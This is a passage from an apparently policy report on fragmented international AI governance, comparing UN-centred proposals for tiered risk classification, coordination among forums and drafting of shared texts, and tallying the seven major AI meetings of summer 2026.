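| Small groups draft, large ones adopt | Whoever drafts first | Rival texts compete for support | Nobody writes a text |

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), whose leaders work at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the University of Cambridge, proposes discussing risks in tiers. Under the UN, technical experts would discuss routine risks, and specialised international and regional organisations would help with risks to particular sectors. Risks that are highly sensitive or could affect whole systems would go to senior officials and, if necessary, national leaders. The Scientific Panel would help identify and classify risks.

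This would save leaders' time, but governments often dispute how severe an incident is. The report cites the international scale for nuclear accidents as a model for classifying risks. Japan first rated the 2011 Fukushima accident at 4 on that seven-level scale and took a month to raise it to 7. A government would have similar reasons to give a low first rating if one of its companies lost control of an AI model. Any affected state should therefore be able to request a higher tier, and the Panel should give a quick opinion. Even that would be too slow for a crisis that lasts minutes, and the Panel covers only non-military AI.

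In *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, Nabil proposes dividing the work by subject among existing UN bodies, since weapons, surveillance and economic development need different experts. Working groups would identify where the UN has an advantage, and governments could create specialised bodies later if they needed them. The plan works for a subject that clearly belongs to one body, such as telecommunications standards, but a model that can find flaws in both hospital software and an army's network falls under several.

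At the meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarised in August 2026, one participant described the UN's most plausible role as the conductor of an orchestra, coordinating existing institutions without writing new frameworks. One simple argument for such a coordinator is that it reduces the number of links forums need to keep in touch. Fifteen forums that all deal with each other directly need 105 links (n(n−1)/2 for n forums), but only 15 if they go through a coordinator.

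The UN would find it hard to coordinate the various AI forums, because they have not agreed on a common aim and it has no authority over the G7 or Pax Silica. Its environment programme had the same problem with overlapping treaties. Washington might accept the UN as a coordinator, because that role creates no rules. The Dialogue is the obvious place for this work, but its mandate covers only one more session.

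Documents can help several forums coordinate their work. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposal that calls some texts "anchors" and the texts that build on them "hooks". The OECD's principles come closest to a universal anchor. A published comparison of two frameworks could show a company that following one already meets most of the other's requirements. This approach doesn't require any forum to give up authority, but the experts at that meeting warned that too many anchors would defeat the purpose.

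In the fourth plan, a small group drafts a text and a larger one adopts it, as with the UN's cyber norms and the OECD's principles. Kerry and colleagues value the speed of small groups, but accept that the G7 needs to involve more governments in what it produces. Rival drafts need not cause deadlock if they commit states to little. In 2024, the United States and China each sponsored a General Assembly resolution on AI and supported the other's.

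The lack of a draft text is a bigger problem. Domestic surveillance barely came up at the Global Dialogue and is mostly absent from the military forums, and the governments that use it most have little reason to write the first text. Incident reporting is better placed because the OECD's definition could serve as a draft for all UN members to amend at the second Dialogue.

### What many forums cost

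The summer of 2026 shows what the present arrangement demands of a foreign ministry. Between 15 June and 25 July, governments discussed AI at seven large meetings in four countries:

| Date | Meeting | Country |
|---|---|---|
| 15–17 June | G7 summit | France |
| 25–26 June | Pax Silica summit | United States |
| 6–7 July | UN Global Dialogue | Switzerland |
| 6–10 July | World Summit on the Information Society Forum | Switzerland |
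| 7–10 July | AI for Good Global Summit | Switzerland |
| 17–20 July | World AI Conference | China |
| 23–25 July | APEC digital and AI meetings | China |

Few countries had reason to attend all seven. South Korea came close, as a guest of the G7 and a member of both Pax Silica and APEC. Holding three meetings in Geneva in one week saved on air fares, but all three were in session on 7 July, so a diplomat attending alone had to choose one at a time. The same problem had led small states to ask for a single forum on cyber security.

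The number of documents is also growing. Camelli and de Mooij cite a count of 2,220 AI governance initiatives worldwide in November 2025, and Kerry and colleagues cite a 2023 study of 200 sets of ethical principles and guidelines. These totals don't measure waste, because many of the texts apply to one country or company, and repetition can show that people agree. Kerry and colleagues note that the same values recur in much of this literature.

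According to the experts whose views Tanner, Belle and colleagues summarise, even small differences in wording can still make organisations spend effort reconciling overlapping requirements that they could spend on improving their safeguards. Small organisations and public bodies suffer most. But the experts did not want a single set of rules, because it might settle at the lowest standard that everyone could accept. They also distinguished real disagreement from countries moving in the same direction at different speeds.

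A gap in what forums cover can be harder to notice than duplicated work, because frequent meetings give the impression that someone is dealing with everything. Australia belongs to the OECD, the network of safety institutes, Pax Silica, APEC and the UN, but it learned of the Medicare breach from a belated email from OpenAI.
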